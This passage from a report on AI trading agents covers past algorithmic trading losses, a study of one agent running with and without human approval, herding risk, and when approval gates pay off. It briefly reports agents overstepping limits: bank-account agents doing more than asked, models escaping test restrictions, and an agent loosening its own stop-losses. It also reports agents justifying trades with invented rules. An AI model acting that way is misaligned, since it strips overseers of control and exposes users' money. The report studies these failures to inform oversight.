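Staff at Knight and Citigroup were present and had accurate warnings early enough to prevent most or all of the loss, but they ended the incidents too late. Citigroup's trader noticed the error while checking a colleague's booking, not because of an alert, and then took about three and a half minutes to cancel. At its average pace, the algorithm would have sold roughly another $350 million of shares in that time. Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it.

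Citigroup's hard blocks worked in the same minute that the trader was overriding the soft ones. Together with the later suspensions and the seven rejected orders, they held back about 94% of the basket, but the remaining $26 billion or so was still almost 450 times the intended sale. Actual sales stayed at $1.4 billion mainly because the algorithm was spreading its orders over the day. An algorithm that sold everything at once could have caused a much larger loss under the same limits and in the same 14 minutes.

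A limit also has to apply to the quantity that goes wrong. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so a maximum order size would not have stopped them. Citigroup limited each company's shares but not the basket's total. An agent that can place orders repeatedly therefore needs a cap on each order and on the daily total, including open orders.

These cases can't show how often people miss warnings in general, because regulators investigate failures and rarely publish notices about traders who read a pop-up and cancel a bad order. The evidence for hard limits is stronger in one respect, because the Citigroup notices record which orders the limits stopped and which the trader let through on the same morning.

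### Which causes are specific to language models?

Most of the causes predate AI agents. Knight's loss involved untested code and an incomplete installation, and Citigroup's involved a number typed in the wrong field and software that replaced a missing price with −1. An agent that calls ordinary trading software can run into any of these problems. Even Lobstar Wilde's loss began with a crash that wiped out unsaved information, which can happen to any program. As in Knight's failure, the part of the system that acted lacked information recorded elsewhere.

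The language model added a plausible guess about the missing fact. A conventional tipping program would normally carry the amount it had just bought into the transfer, in steps fixed by its programmer. Lobstar Wilde chose its own steps, rebuilt its routine from old conversations, and mistook the wallet's balance for the amount it had just bought. A conventional program that lost its records might have stopped with an error, but the agent carried on with a routine that looked normal. Older trading programs also could not read a stranger's story and decide to send money in response.

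### Losses at regulated firms

Two news searches found no documented case of a language-model agent causing a trading loss at a regulated firm. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a firm may not publicise a small loss. For instance, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2024 notice describes a $2.7 million trading loss at Citigroup from six years earlier, in May 2018.

The nearest reports concern unauthorised actions and precautions. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* discusses an Axios report that customers' own agents had apparently done more inside US bank accounts than they were asked to, but the reports do not establish any financial loss. Several US banks have also begun to restrict their own agents further and to check the kill switches that shut them down. Mediafax's *Băncile americane, în alertă din cauza inteligenței artificiale. Ce riscuri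 au descoperit*, citing Reuters, attributes this to OpenAI's experimental models escaping their test restrictions in July 2026, not to a trading loss. It also reports that large banks already use agents in payments and trading.

Private investors have reported poor results, but a bad investment is different from a malfunction. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer whose agent, paper trading with $100,000, made a string of losing trades in its first week. After more tuning, it gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with roughly 4.5% for the S&P 500.

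## What happened when one trading agent ran with and without human approval?

A trader and several automatic limits dealt with the same order in Citigroup's error, and nobody can test what would have happened without the trader. For an AI agent, the closest comparison with and without human approval comes from AllPath, a personal trading agent that revises its own trading rules. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes two and a half weeks in August 2026 when the operator had to approve every revision from the agent's nightly review, followed by five weeks when those revisions took effect automatically. The operator rejected two proposals that had passed every check in the code, and later removed more than half of the rules that the agent had added without approval. But human approval would also have missed some of the most serious faults.

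### How AllPath works

AllPath trades US shares and options in a paper-trading account at a broker. It also tracks a second account that mirrors the operator's real holdings. It can't send orders for that account, and the operator places any approved trades by hand.

Each strategy is a text file with a thesis (the reasons for owning a share), a list of rules, a status and an authorisation level. The sample file published with the code is for Nvidia. One rule buys $8,000 of shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205. Another sells the whole holding if the price is below $170, and a third sells 30% of the holding once it has gained more than 40%. When a rule is triggered, the agent notifies the operator, prepares an order for approval or trades immediately, depending on the authorisation level.

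A program called the sentinel checks the rules of every active strategy against live prices every 15 to 60 minutes while the market is open. It does this without a language model. Once a rule fires, it cannot fire again until the operator rearms it.

The language model, Claude Opus 5, does its most important work in the nightly review after the market closes. It receives a code-generated summary of the day, including trades, price moves and the full strategy files. It can look up more data, then writes a report and may propose revisions to the theses and rules. The operator can also talk to a chat agent, which can propose orders and revisions but can't approve them.

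In AllPath the model mostly writes rules that code carries out, whereas in most of the designs tested in backtests a model decides on each trade. A bad revision to the rules may therefore have no effect for weeks, until the price reaches the level it set.

### Checks by code, the agent and a person

Zhang divides the checking between three "verifiers". Code checks anything with a definite right answer. It caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day, with further caps on buying options. It also accepts a revision only if the current file is identical to the one the agent worked from, the version number goes up, and nothing but the thesis and rules changes. Because of the last condition, the agent can't give itself permission to trade without approval or stop the sentinel from watching a strategy.

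The agent checks its own work in the nightly review, within limits that code enforces. It gets at most 12 rounds of tool use and has no tool for placing orders or approving anything. AllPath saves every step so the operator can read it later.

The operator judges whether a proposal is a good idea. For a revision, the approval screen compares the proposed file with the current one. For an order, it shows the price when the rule fired and the current price. In a sample screen, a rule to buy shares in the chipmaker AMD below $155 fired at $154.62, but the price had risen 6.2% to $164.15 by the time of the review.

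### The first period: six proposals

From 11 to 27 August, the nightly review proposed six revisions. The operator approved four and rejected two. The median wait for a decision was 8.8 hours, and waits ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, the longest over a weekend. Zhang says the operator usually decides the next morning because the review runs after the market closes, and considers that acceptable for changes to a long-term plan.

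The first proposal corrected a mistake. The Nvidia strategy then in use had a target of 0.2, meaning 20% of the portfolio, but one of its buying rules had the condition "position weight below 12", meant as 12%. Unless the investor borrows, a holding's weight can't exceed 1 when written as a fraction, so the condition was always true and the cap had no effect. The nightly review found the mismatch and proposed caps of 0.16 and 0.2, which the operator approved. Code had accepted the original file because 12 is a valid number. A test that rejects any weight above 1 would have caught the mistake.

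The same proposal removed a rule to buy more shares when the price was rising, because a purchase under that rule had just raised the average cost by 2.4%. The approval screen only lets the operator accept or reject the whole proposal. To keep the buying rule, the operator would have had to reject the proposal and leave the caps broken until the agent proposed a separate fix.

The two rejected proposals concerned the chipmakers TSMC, on 21 August, and Nvidia, on 27 August. Both shares had risen, and the existing rules would trigger a purchase only after a fall that now looked far off. In each case, the agent proposed buying more near the current price, and for Nvidia it also proposed raising the caps on the holding's size. The operator believed chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to come back down.

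Both proposals passed every code check because those checks only test whether the file is intact and whether the agent stayed within its permissions. An instruction to buy Nvidia below $215 meets both conditions whether or not it is a good investment. Zhang argues that only a person can settle a disagreement between two consistent views of the market. This claim may be too strong, because the agent's memory includes a profile of the operator, and a sentence there giving the operator's view of chip cycles might have prevented both proposals. The operator would still have had to form that view and think to write it down.

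It is also unclear whether the rejections were good decisions, because Zhang reports neither the account's return nor what the two purchases would have earned. The explanation for the rejections comes from the operator's memory, recorded on 12 September, about two to three weeks after the decisions.

### The second period: 56 automatic revisions

On the evening of 27 August, the day of the Nvidia rejection, the operator stopped requiring approval for revisions from the nightly review. Revisions proposed in chat still needed approval.

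| Source of the revisions | Approval needed? | Proposed | Applied | Rejected by the operator | Replaced by a newer draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, 11–27 August | Yes | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nightly review, 28 August–2 October | No | 56 | 56 | – | 0 |
| Chat, 28 August–2 October | Yes | 57 | 53 | 1 | 3 |

Each automatic revision took effect within about two minutes. If the Nvidia proposal had come a day later, its higher caps on the holding would have taken effect just as quickly. Those caps are not hard limits in this set-up because the agent can rewrite them, though it cannot change the caps on order value and daily trades.

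Code rejected none of the 56 revisions, but this is weak evidence of their quality. AllPath already checks the format when the agent submits a proposal, and two minutes leaves little time for another change to the same file. The checks were more useful in chat, where proposals could wait longer. On 8 September, newer drafts replaced three old ones, and code cancelled the old approval links so that nobody could apply an outdated version.

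In the paper account, the agent also revised its strategies nearly three times as often without human approval, going from 6 proposals in about 13 trading days to 32 revisions in about 25. Removing approval may not be the cause, since the market had changed, and one idea applied to several strategies can count as several revisions. The other 24 revisions came from the account that mirrors the operator's real holdings, where nightly reviews began on 14 September.

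All 56 rewrote the strategy's thesis, and 49 also edited existing rules. Sixteen of them added a total of 19 rules. Four changes moved the stop-loss, the price at which a strategy would sell to limit its loss, closer to the market price. Five moved it further away, which allowed a larger loss before selling, so the agent loosened some of its own safeguards without human approval. Zhang interprets the moves in both directions as the agent adjusting its price levels as the market moved.

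### What the operator removed afterwards

By the end of the period, the operator had used the chat agent to remove 11 of the 19 added rules, a median of eight days after they were added (range 1 to 17). A later nightly review removed two more. The largest group of removals involved one rule, for selling options to salvage some of their value. The agent added it to four strategies on 31 August, and the operator removed it from all four on 8 September, probably in one decision. If that rule counts once, the operator removed 8 of 16 additions.

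A removal doesn't prove that a rule was wrong. The operator may have reorganised the strategy for another reason or misjudged a good rule, or the price may have moved so far that the rule no longer mattered. A surviving rule may still be unsound if the operator didn't notice it or the price never reached its trigger. Zhang reports the counts without judging individual rules, and does not report how many of the removed rules had already caused a trade.

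The operator never restored any of the 67 edited conditions to its previous value. The edits may have been better than the additions, or the operator may have missed some edits, since a changed number in an old rule is harder to spot in a file than a new rule.

Zhang concludes that human oversight moved later rather than disappearing. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the delays have different consequences. While a proposal waits 8.8 hours for approval, the account goes without a potentially useful change. When the operator reviews a rule only after it takes effect, the agent can trade for a week on a rule the operator would have rejected. Late review also depends on someone continuing to check, and the operator of a personal experiment probably checks more closely than most customers would.

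### Approving individual orders

The comparison provides little evidence about approving trades because only 12 share orders went through the approval queue over both periods. The operator approved 11 and rejected one. Other orders came from rules authorised to trade immediately, so only code checked them.

The few orders that waited for approval show how delay can worsen the price of a trade. They waited about 20 to 120 minutes, according to the agent's notes. On 21 September, a rule to sell shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038, 1.1% lower. On 7 October, a rule to buy below $1,030 led to a purchase at $1,034. The agent concluded that it should treat each trigger as accurate to within about 1% and not regard such trades as a fault in the rule. If the price had already crossed back when the operator approved the orders, rechecking it just before sending them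 would have stopped both trades, but the account would then have missed the sale.

### Faults that approval would not have caught

Zhang lists 20 faults and design lessons. A separate reviewer, who deliberately tried to break the software, found 13 of them before the code went live. Six more appeared in operation. The operator found three of these, and code or the agent's own checks caught the other three. The remaining item records a design decision.

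In one case, all four live strategies had the status "draft" for days. The sentinel watches only active strategies, so none of their stop-losses could fire, yet every screen showed them as normal. An approval gate could not have revealed this, because it shows proposed actions and an unwatched strategy produces none. Only a person can activate a strategy in AllPath, so the missing step required a human. The operator eventually noticed and added a permanent "not monitored" label to every screen where such a strategy appears. Another line now shows when the sentinel last checked prices.

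The second fault occurred during the automatic period, when AllPath tried to trade options while the market was closed. The broker's reply contained a success code but no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, although the broker had never created them, and five rules switched off as if the trades had been placed. The operator discovered this while reading the journal, and AllPath now treats any reply without an order number as an error. The fault is not evidence against automatic revisions, because the switch on 27 August affected changes to rules, and these orders did not need approval in either period.

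A smaller mistake misled the operator directly. AllPath showed an order's submission time, 16:27 on a Monday, as the time of the trade, which took place at 09:34 the next day. Even a careful person can't make a sound decision from wrong information. AllPath now labels the two times separately.

Requiring approval might have helped in some of these cases by making the operator look at the account more often. But the operator found the unwatched strategies and missing orders by inspecting the system rather than by answering approval requests. A firm that relies only on approval requests could therefore miss both problems.

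### How much one deployment can show

The operator rejected only two of six proposals in the first period, so the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78% (at 95% confidence). These rejections also can't be compared directly with the later removals, because rejections count whole proposals and removals count single rules. The market changed between the two periods as well, with a rally in August and different conditions in September, so the change in approval is not the only possible cause of any difference.

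For comparison, the operator rejected only 1 of 57 proposals made in chat during the same weeks. But those proposals came out of conversations with the operator, who had probably asked for many of the changes. A better test would randomly assign each proposal from the nightly review to human approval or automatic application, then compare what happened to the rules.

The operator is also the paper's first author and chose which incidents to describe and how to interpret them. The code and a daily journal of the paper-trading account are public, but the journal begins on 31 August, after the approval period ended. The counts come from internal records that outsiders can't inspect.

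No money was at risk in the paper account. Zhang suggests that an operator with real money might be more vigilant or might override the agent out of anxiety. If the effect could go either way, the findings about human checking are not the "lower bound" Zhang calls them.

The emergency brake is also untested because the account never fell far enough to trigger it. If the account had fallen by more than a set percentage from its peak, AllPath would have required approval for revisions again until the operator reset it. Trading under existing rules could still have continued, so the brake is weaker than a kill switch that stops the system and cancels open orders.

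### Similar deployments

Nobody appears to have replicated the study. Three other reports describe agents running for weeks or months, but none compares the same agent with and without human approval.

In the largest trial with real money, 3,505 agents traded 12 crypto tokens with their users' money for 21 days in early 2026 (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*). Users could set a strategy, pause the agent or sell everything in an emergency, but they could not approve individual trades. Code limited the size of each trade and how far the actual price could differ from the expected one. In tests before the launch, agents justified 57% of their decisions to sell with trading rules they had invented. New instructions, including one not to treat earlier decisions as precedents, cut this to 3%. In AllPath, an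 invented rule can't trigger an automatic sale unless it is first added to a strategy file, where the operator can see it.

The same group also ran a second set of agents, mostly with simulated money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) found that the users' settings affected risk more than the agents' reasoning did. Agents that followed price trends at the highest trading frequency held about 11% of positions but accounted for 62% of liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because its losses have nearly used up the money backing it. Having agents state how far the price was from liquidation didn't help. Those that did had 5.8% of their positions liquidated, against 1.2% for the others, probably because they were already taking more risk. These results are a reason to be cautious about relying on an agent to check itself,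 and they suggest that approving the settings may matter more than approving each trade.

The closest parallel to AllPath's unwatched strategies comes from Hygentra, a company that develops trading agents. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, analysed 2,627 positions held by four of the company's agents, 18% of which involved real orders. For 28 days, one agent exceeded its limit of five open positions. In August a configuration change switched off stop-losses and profit targets for all four agents for 13 days while they were placing real orders. The market then rose sharply, and the missing safeguards made one losing agent look profitable. Its returns on individual trades added up to a gain of 9.9 percentage points over the whole study, but to a loss of 4.7 points without the trades affected by the outage.

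## What happens when many investors run similar agents?

So far, each test and loss has involved one operator or firm. An agent can behave sensibly on its own and still contribute to a market fall if thousands of other investors run agents that reach the same conclusion at the same time. There appears to be no documented case of language-model agents causing such a fall, but researchers have begun to measure how similar these agents' decisions are.

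### How separate decisions become one large trade

When the share that closed at $50 falls to $46 on bad news, many investors' workflows start in the same minute, because many will have picked a round number such as 8% for their trigger. The agents fetch the same filing and headlines, and many use the same model and a template from the same library. Their summaries tend to agree, so their sell orders arrive together and push the price down. That starts the workflows of investors who chose 10% or 12%, whose sell orders push it down further.

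Suppose that 10,000 investors each hold 100 shares of the same stock. Each investor's workflow starts when the price falls a set percentage below yesterday's close: 8% for 4,000 investors, 10% for 3,000, 12% for 2,000 and 15% for 1,000. Each agent then has a 60% chance of selling its 100 shares and a 40% chance of buying 100 more. Every 100,000 shares of net selling lower the price by $0.50, or 1% of yesterday's close, and nobody else trades.

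If the agents decide independently, about 2,400 of the first 4,000 sell and 1,600 buy. Net sales of 80,000 shares take the price to $45.60, 8.8% below the close, and no further triggers fire.

Now suppose the agents share so much that they always make the same decision. Each one still has a 60% chance of selling, but they either all sell or all buy. If they sell, the price falls in three rounds.

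| | Agents triggered | Shares sold | Price afterwards | Fall from the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | – | – | $46.00 | 8% |
| Round 1 | 4,000 | 400,000 | $44.00 | 12% |
| Round 2 | 5,000 | 500,000 | $41.50 | 17% |
| Round 3 | 1,000 | 100,000 | $41.00 | 18% |

If the verdict is to buy, the price rises to $48 instead. An investor could not tell the two situations apart by testing a single agent many times, because it would sell 60% of the time in both.

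Agents can cause trouble even when only some of them sell. If 70% sell at each stage, the price fall stops at 9.6%. If 80% sell, it reaches 13.4%, because the extra sales push the price low enough to set off the next group of triggers.

The example probably overstates the danger, because other investors would normally buy as the price dropped, and price impact usually grows more slowly than the size of a sale. Selling a million shares of a company as heavily traded as Nvidia would hardly affect the price. Ten thousand investors equal about 7% of the agentic accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, so a smaller company's stock would have to be unusually popular to attract that many.

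### Evidence that models choose alike

Using models from different vendors would offer some protection if the models made unrelated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

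A third is a low benchmark, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and unconnected people would also tend to pick them. But the researchers found a similar pattern when models rated job applicants. They simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If the rankings were unrelated, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere, but with the real models around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates whom any good method would reject, so the gap may not be purely error. Still, it suggests that investors who choose different models could all overlook the same company.

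Share portfolios provide more direct evidence. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several models for *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, a preliminary working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The models favoured large companies whose shares had recently risen and were expensive relative to the companies' accounting value. Media attention was the main influence on which shares they recommended.

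*AI managed household portfolios*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, reports that data collection began in August 2025 and covered two versions of ChatGPT and one model each from Anthropic, Google and xAI. On average, semiconductor companies made up 40.9% of the portfolios. ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about 20 stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia, while Gemini's portfolios typically held four or five stocks. The average recommended company had 156,800 news articles, against 16,500 for the average company in the database. The recommended companies' book value averaged 24% of their market value, against 71% for the full sample.

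In preliminary tests, the wording and tone of the request did not change the answers, so investors who write their own instructions instead of using a shared template may still end up with much the same shares. The portfolios beat the S&P 500 by about 1.7 percentage points over six months, but they beat shares with similar characteristics by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) reported that the study focused on how the models might serve an untrained household investor, not a professional who might ask more precise questions. A CFA Institute blog post (2026) argues that professionals' portfolios could also drift towards crowded shares, without anyone choosing this, if the tools they use to find ideas keep highlighting popular companies. Households bought shares of companies in the news long before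 chatbots existed, so it is unclear how much crowding the models add.

Because many investors hold the same shares, one piece of bad news about Nvidia would start a large number of workflows for accounts that all have shares to sell, although the shared holdings do not cause a crash by themselves.

### Evidence that models don't follow the crowd

A Federal Reserve staff experiment seems to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd, meaning they ignore their own information and copy other traders. An earlier experiment had tested 32 finance professionals in London, and Hansen and Lee repeated it with four language models instead.

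In the experiment, news makes a share worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and also sees the current price and the earlier trades. The trader decides what to do if the signal is good and if it is bad. A trader who would buy in both cases because most others have bought is herding.

In one version of the experiment, the price reacts slowly because the dealer who sets it doesn't know whether there has been any news, so copying earlier traders can be profitable. The table shows the results of this version.

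| | Professionals | Models | Models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The models' independence was partly a mistake. In one case, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. The model valued the share at 0.7 × 100 = 70 after a good signal and 0.3 × 100 = 30 after a bad one, so it would have sold on a bad signal. But the earlier purchases were evidence that other traders had received good signals. With that evidence included, the share was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so the model should have bought either way.

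The models herded in nearly half of their decisions once the instructions told them when herding would be profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a revised version of the paper, point out that financial firms would probably tune their own agents for profit. The low rate of herding may therefore not hold for agents built for trading. The four models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Models in Alpha Arena, the live trading contest, also made "wildly different decisions when given identical instructions", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich*. Differences between models help less if most investors use the same one, and customers of Robinhood Agents can choose from only three. Random variation between runs of the same model could help more, because it makes the agents behave more like the independent ones in the example.

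### How both findings can be true

Agents can act alike without copying one another. In the Federal Reserve experiment, a computer drew a separate signal for each trader, so traders who relied on their own signals often made different choices. Agents that read the same news feed effectively receive the same signal. If 4,000 agents each act on a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, about 2,800 will be right. If they all act on one such signal, there is a 30% chance that all 4,000 will be wrong. Ignoring other agents' choices doesn't reduce that risk, because they all have the same information.

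Hansen and Lee mention this problem, which economists call "spurious herding", but do not test it in their experiment. They suggest that the models' reliance on private information could make market reactions more varied. That seems plausible for firms with their own research, but much less plausible for retail investors whose agents all search the same public sources.

In a variation on the experiment, the researchers changed the signal colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news. Claude 3.5 then bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision. Its agents weren't following the market, but anyone relying on that model would have made the same mistake. The newer Claude 3.7 was largely unaffected, so better models may avoid this particular error.

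Better models could still increase the risk to the whole market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a market simulation in which more capable models behaved more alike. Their agreement helped prices reflect the asset's value when their information was accurate, but was harmful when they shared the same misinformation. A false headline like the one about tariffs in 2025 could therefore do more damage in a market of capable, similar agents than in one with a mixture of weaker agents.

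### The quant losses of August 2007

Similar strategies caused large losses well before language models. In the week of 6 August 2007, several "quant" hedge funds, which used computer models to choose shares, suffered unprecedented losses. They bought shares their models rated highly and bet against those rated poorly. Each fund had its own code, but many used similar measures, such as a company's accounting value relative to its share price.

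Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, argue that the losses began when at least one large fund sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more cash. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also held, and closing its bets against other shares raised the prices of shares those funds had bet against. The similar funds lost money on both. On 9 August, these losses triggered stop-losses and rules requiring funds to reduce their borrowing, which led to more sales. Prices largely recovered the next day.

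In a later study, Khandani and Lo (2011) identified a small wave of selling on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a larger one from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. From 8 August, the market temporarily lost some of the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, which left less money to absorb the sales. In the worked example, each sale would then move the price further just as more agents try to sell.

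Similar holdings and similar rules for cutting losses were enough to make the funds sell together in 2007, even if none of them had misread anything or knew about the others. Borrowed money made their situation worse. An investor who trades only with savings can't face a lender's demand for cash, but a stop-loss can still force that investor's agent to sell at the same moment as everyone else's.

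### The Bank of England's warnings

In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said the Bank's tests of AI risks would focus on herding that could amplify selling when markets are under stress, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reported that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a similar warning about generative AI in February 2025.

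In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that agents could make prices swing more sharply in a crisis if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers", especially if their objectives have drifted from the original ones. She said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Supervisors therefore need to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

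She also considered it unrealistic to rely on a person being involved in every action an agent takes. She raised market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches as possible alternatives to investigate, but the speech did not propose a rule. These measures would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

Breeden's warning is a forecast. The Federal Reserve experiment gives some reason to doubt that agents will herd in the strict sense, by copying one another, but she is concerned that they will respond alike to the same trigger, which they can do without copying.

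### Why an approval gate at one firm is not enough

In the worked example, each of the first 4,000 investors could receive a request to sell 100 shares at $46. A careful person could approve it, because the price is correct, the news is true, the order is small, and the screen doesn't show that 3,999 other people have the same request. A hard limit on order size would also let it through.

Showing them might not help much either. Rejecting one order would remove only 100 shares from a total of a million, and an investor who expected the others to sell would have a reason to approve quickly and get $46 instead of $41.

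Approval gates could still reduce the risk by accident, because people answer their phones at different times. AllPath's orders waited between 20 minutes and two hours for approval. If thousands of investors took that long, their orders would reach the market over a much longer period than with approval turned off, and some investors would probably reject theirs.

### What can detect or limit the crowd

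Exchanges can interrupt a fast fall without knowing its cause. They generally block trades in large US companies at prices more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes. For most other shares, the limit is 10%. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes. With an average price of $46, the lower limits would be $43.70 and $41.40. The 5% limit would stop the example's second round of selling partway through. The 10% limit would let the price drop to $41.50 first, and most of the fall would already have happened by then.

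A separate rule halts trading across the US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close, except late in the day. A 20% fall halts trading until the next day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive and people time to check the news, but the agents may still try to sell when trading resumes. Their software should therefore cancel waiting orders during a halt and run the analysis again afterwards. Halts would have done little to reduce the losses of August 2007, which came from moderate price movements across many shares, some up and some down.

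Position data could reveal a crowd before it starts to sell. Khandani and Lo had to infer the 2007 crowd largely from simulated portfolios, because hedge funds keep most of their positions private. Large US investment managers publish their shareholdings quarterly, up to 45 days late, which is too slow. A broker has current data on its own customers, and if it also runs their agents, it could count how many will act at the same price. In the example, it could see 4,000 triggers at 8% and 3,000 more at 10%. Holdings alone would not show this, because two investors with the same shares may plan opposite trades when the price falls. No single broker sees the whole market, so a supervisor would have to combine data from several.

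Staggering the agents' orders means fewer arrive together. Suppose other investors can absorb 10,000 shares a minute without moving the price. If the first 4,000 agents sell at random times over 40 minutes, buyers absorb all 400,000 shares and the price stays near $46. If the agents sell over 20 minutes instead, buyers absorb only half the shares, and the other 200,000 lower the price to $45, where the 10% triggers fire. Scheduled workflows could also start at random times instead of all starting on the hour. But if the bad news is true, the last investors to sell may get a worse price, so few would volunteer to wait. A broker could set the delays for all its customers, ideally with exceptions for stop-losses.

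Supervisors can also test many firms together. Breeden described simulations with several rounds, where participants respond again after learning what the others did. In the example, a supervisor would ask every firm what its agents would do at $46, add up the answers, calculate a new price of $44, and ask again. The second round would reveal the 10% and 12% triggers, which a test of one firm would miss. With agents, the supervisor could run the actual software instead of relying on managers' predictions.

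The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, is building a simulated market for this kind of research with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) and still in progress in June 2026, will compare model-based portfolio managers with rule-based ones and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. Researchers will need to repeat such tests whenever a vendor replaces a widely used model, because the update could change thousands of agents' decisions on the same day.

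## Which steps need a person's decision, and when does approval work?

Requiring a person's approval does little about problems caused by many similar agents, but it can stop one firm's bad order if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. Reviewers often miss the problem, and each request they answer leaves less attention for the next, so a firm has to choose which steps need approval. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, leaves that choice to the firms. Its *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that they consider where to have a "human in the loop" but doesn't specify where. The choice already matters in practice, because Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents that execute trades among the types FINRA's members are beginning to explore.

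### Five tests for an approval gate

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. Code blocks the most dangerous actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person. Trading calls for three more tests: whether the situation is new to the system, whether the decision depends on judgment or arithmetic, and whether a person can act in time.

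An investor who sells by mistake can buy the shares back, but only at the current price and after paying trading costs twice. Restoring the old file undoes a change to the agent's rules, but it does not reverse the trades made under the new rules.

Whether an order is large enough to need a person's approval depends more on the possible loss than on the order's value. Moving $50,000 between two funds that track the same index risks little, while $2,000 spent on options can be lost entirely. The number of orders matters too, because fifty $1,000 orders for the same share carry about the same risk as one $50,000 order.

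A record of 200 correct trades gives some assurance about a rule's next trade, but much less if that trade is its first in a bank's shares. Code can detect novelty only crudely, by flagging the first trade in a company, a price move larger than any in the dry run, an edited template or a new model version. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

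Code should check whether an order exceeds 5% of the portfolio, since that is arithmetic, but deciding whether a lost contract changes the case for owning a share takes judgment. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tested agents on building financial spreadsheets, gives a reason to focus people's time on judgment. Among failed attempts by the 12 Claude and GPT agents, 85% failed because the agent misread something or ignored standard professional practice, and only 13% because it built or delivered the spreadsheet badly. For weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining errors may therefore be ones that simple code can't catch, though the test doesn't show that a person would catch them.

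The last test is whether a person can respond in time. A change to a long-term plan can wait until the next morning for approval, but the 20 to 120 minutes that AllPath's orders waited would be too long for a stop-loss in a falling market. The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers the approval request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause. Pausing a purchase is usually harmless, but pausing a stop-loss leaves the investor holding a falling share.

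| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible loss | New to the system? | What decides it? | Time for a person? | Approval gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research report | Yes, until someone acts on it | None directly | Sometimes | Judgment | Yes | No, but check a sample |
| Alert | Yes, with a correction | None directly | Sometimes | Mostly arithmetic | Often not | No |
| Small rebalancing | At a small cost | Small | Rarely | Arithmetic | Yes | No, use hard limits |
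| Large order | Only at the new price | Large | Often | Judgment | Usually | Yes, unless it reduces risk |
| Change to the agent's own rules | The file, but not the trades | Grows with each trade | Yes | Judgment | Yes | Yes |
| Switch to acting alone | The setting, but not the trades | Up to the hard limits | Yes | Judgment | Yes | Always |

Rebalancing means trading to bring a portfolio back to its target mix, for example by selling $600 of shares when they have grown from 60% to 61% of the portfolio. Once a person has set the target, rebalancing requires little judgment.

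Letting the agent act without approval deserves the most care because that one decision replaces hundreds of later ones. It should take more than a single tap. The software could first show the customer the largest loss the hard limits allow, and go back to asking for approval after 30 days unless the customer renews the setting.

### When review pays for itself

A gate is worth having if the losses it prevents exceed its costs:

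p × c × L > R + D

Here p is the chance that an order is bad, c is the share of bad orders that reviewers catch, L is the average loss avoided by catching one, R is the cost of the reviewer's time per order, and D is the average cost of delay per order.

Suppose 2% of a firm's large orders are bad, reviewers catch 60% of those, and each one caught saves $20,000. Review costs $25 of an analyst's time and $40 in delay, or $65. The benefit is

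0.02 × 0.60 × $20,000 = $240

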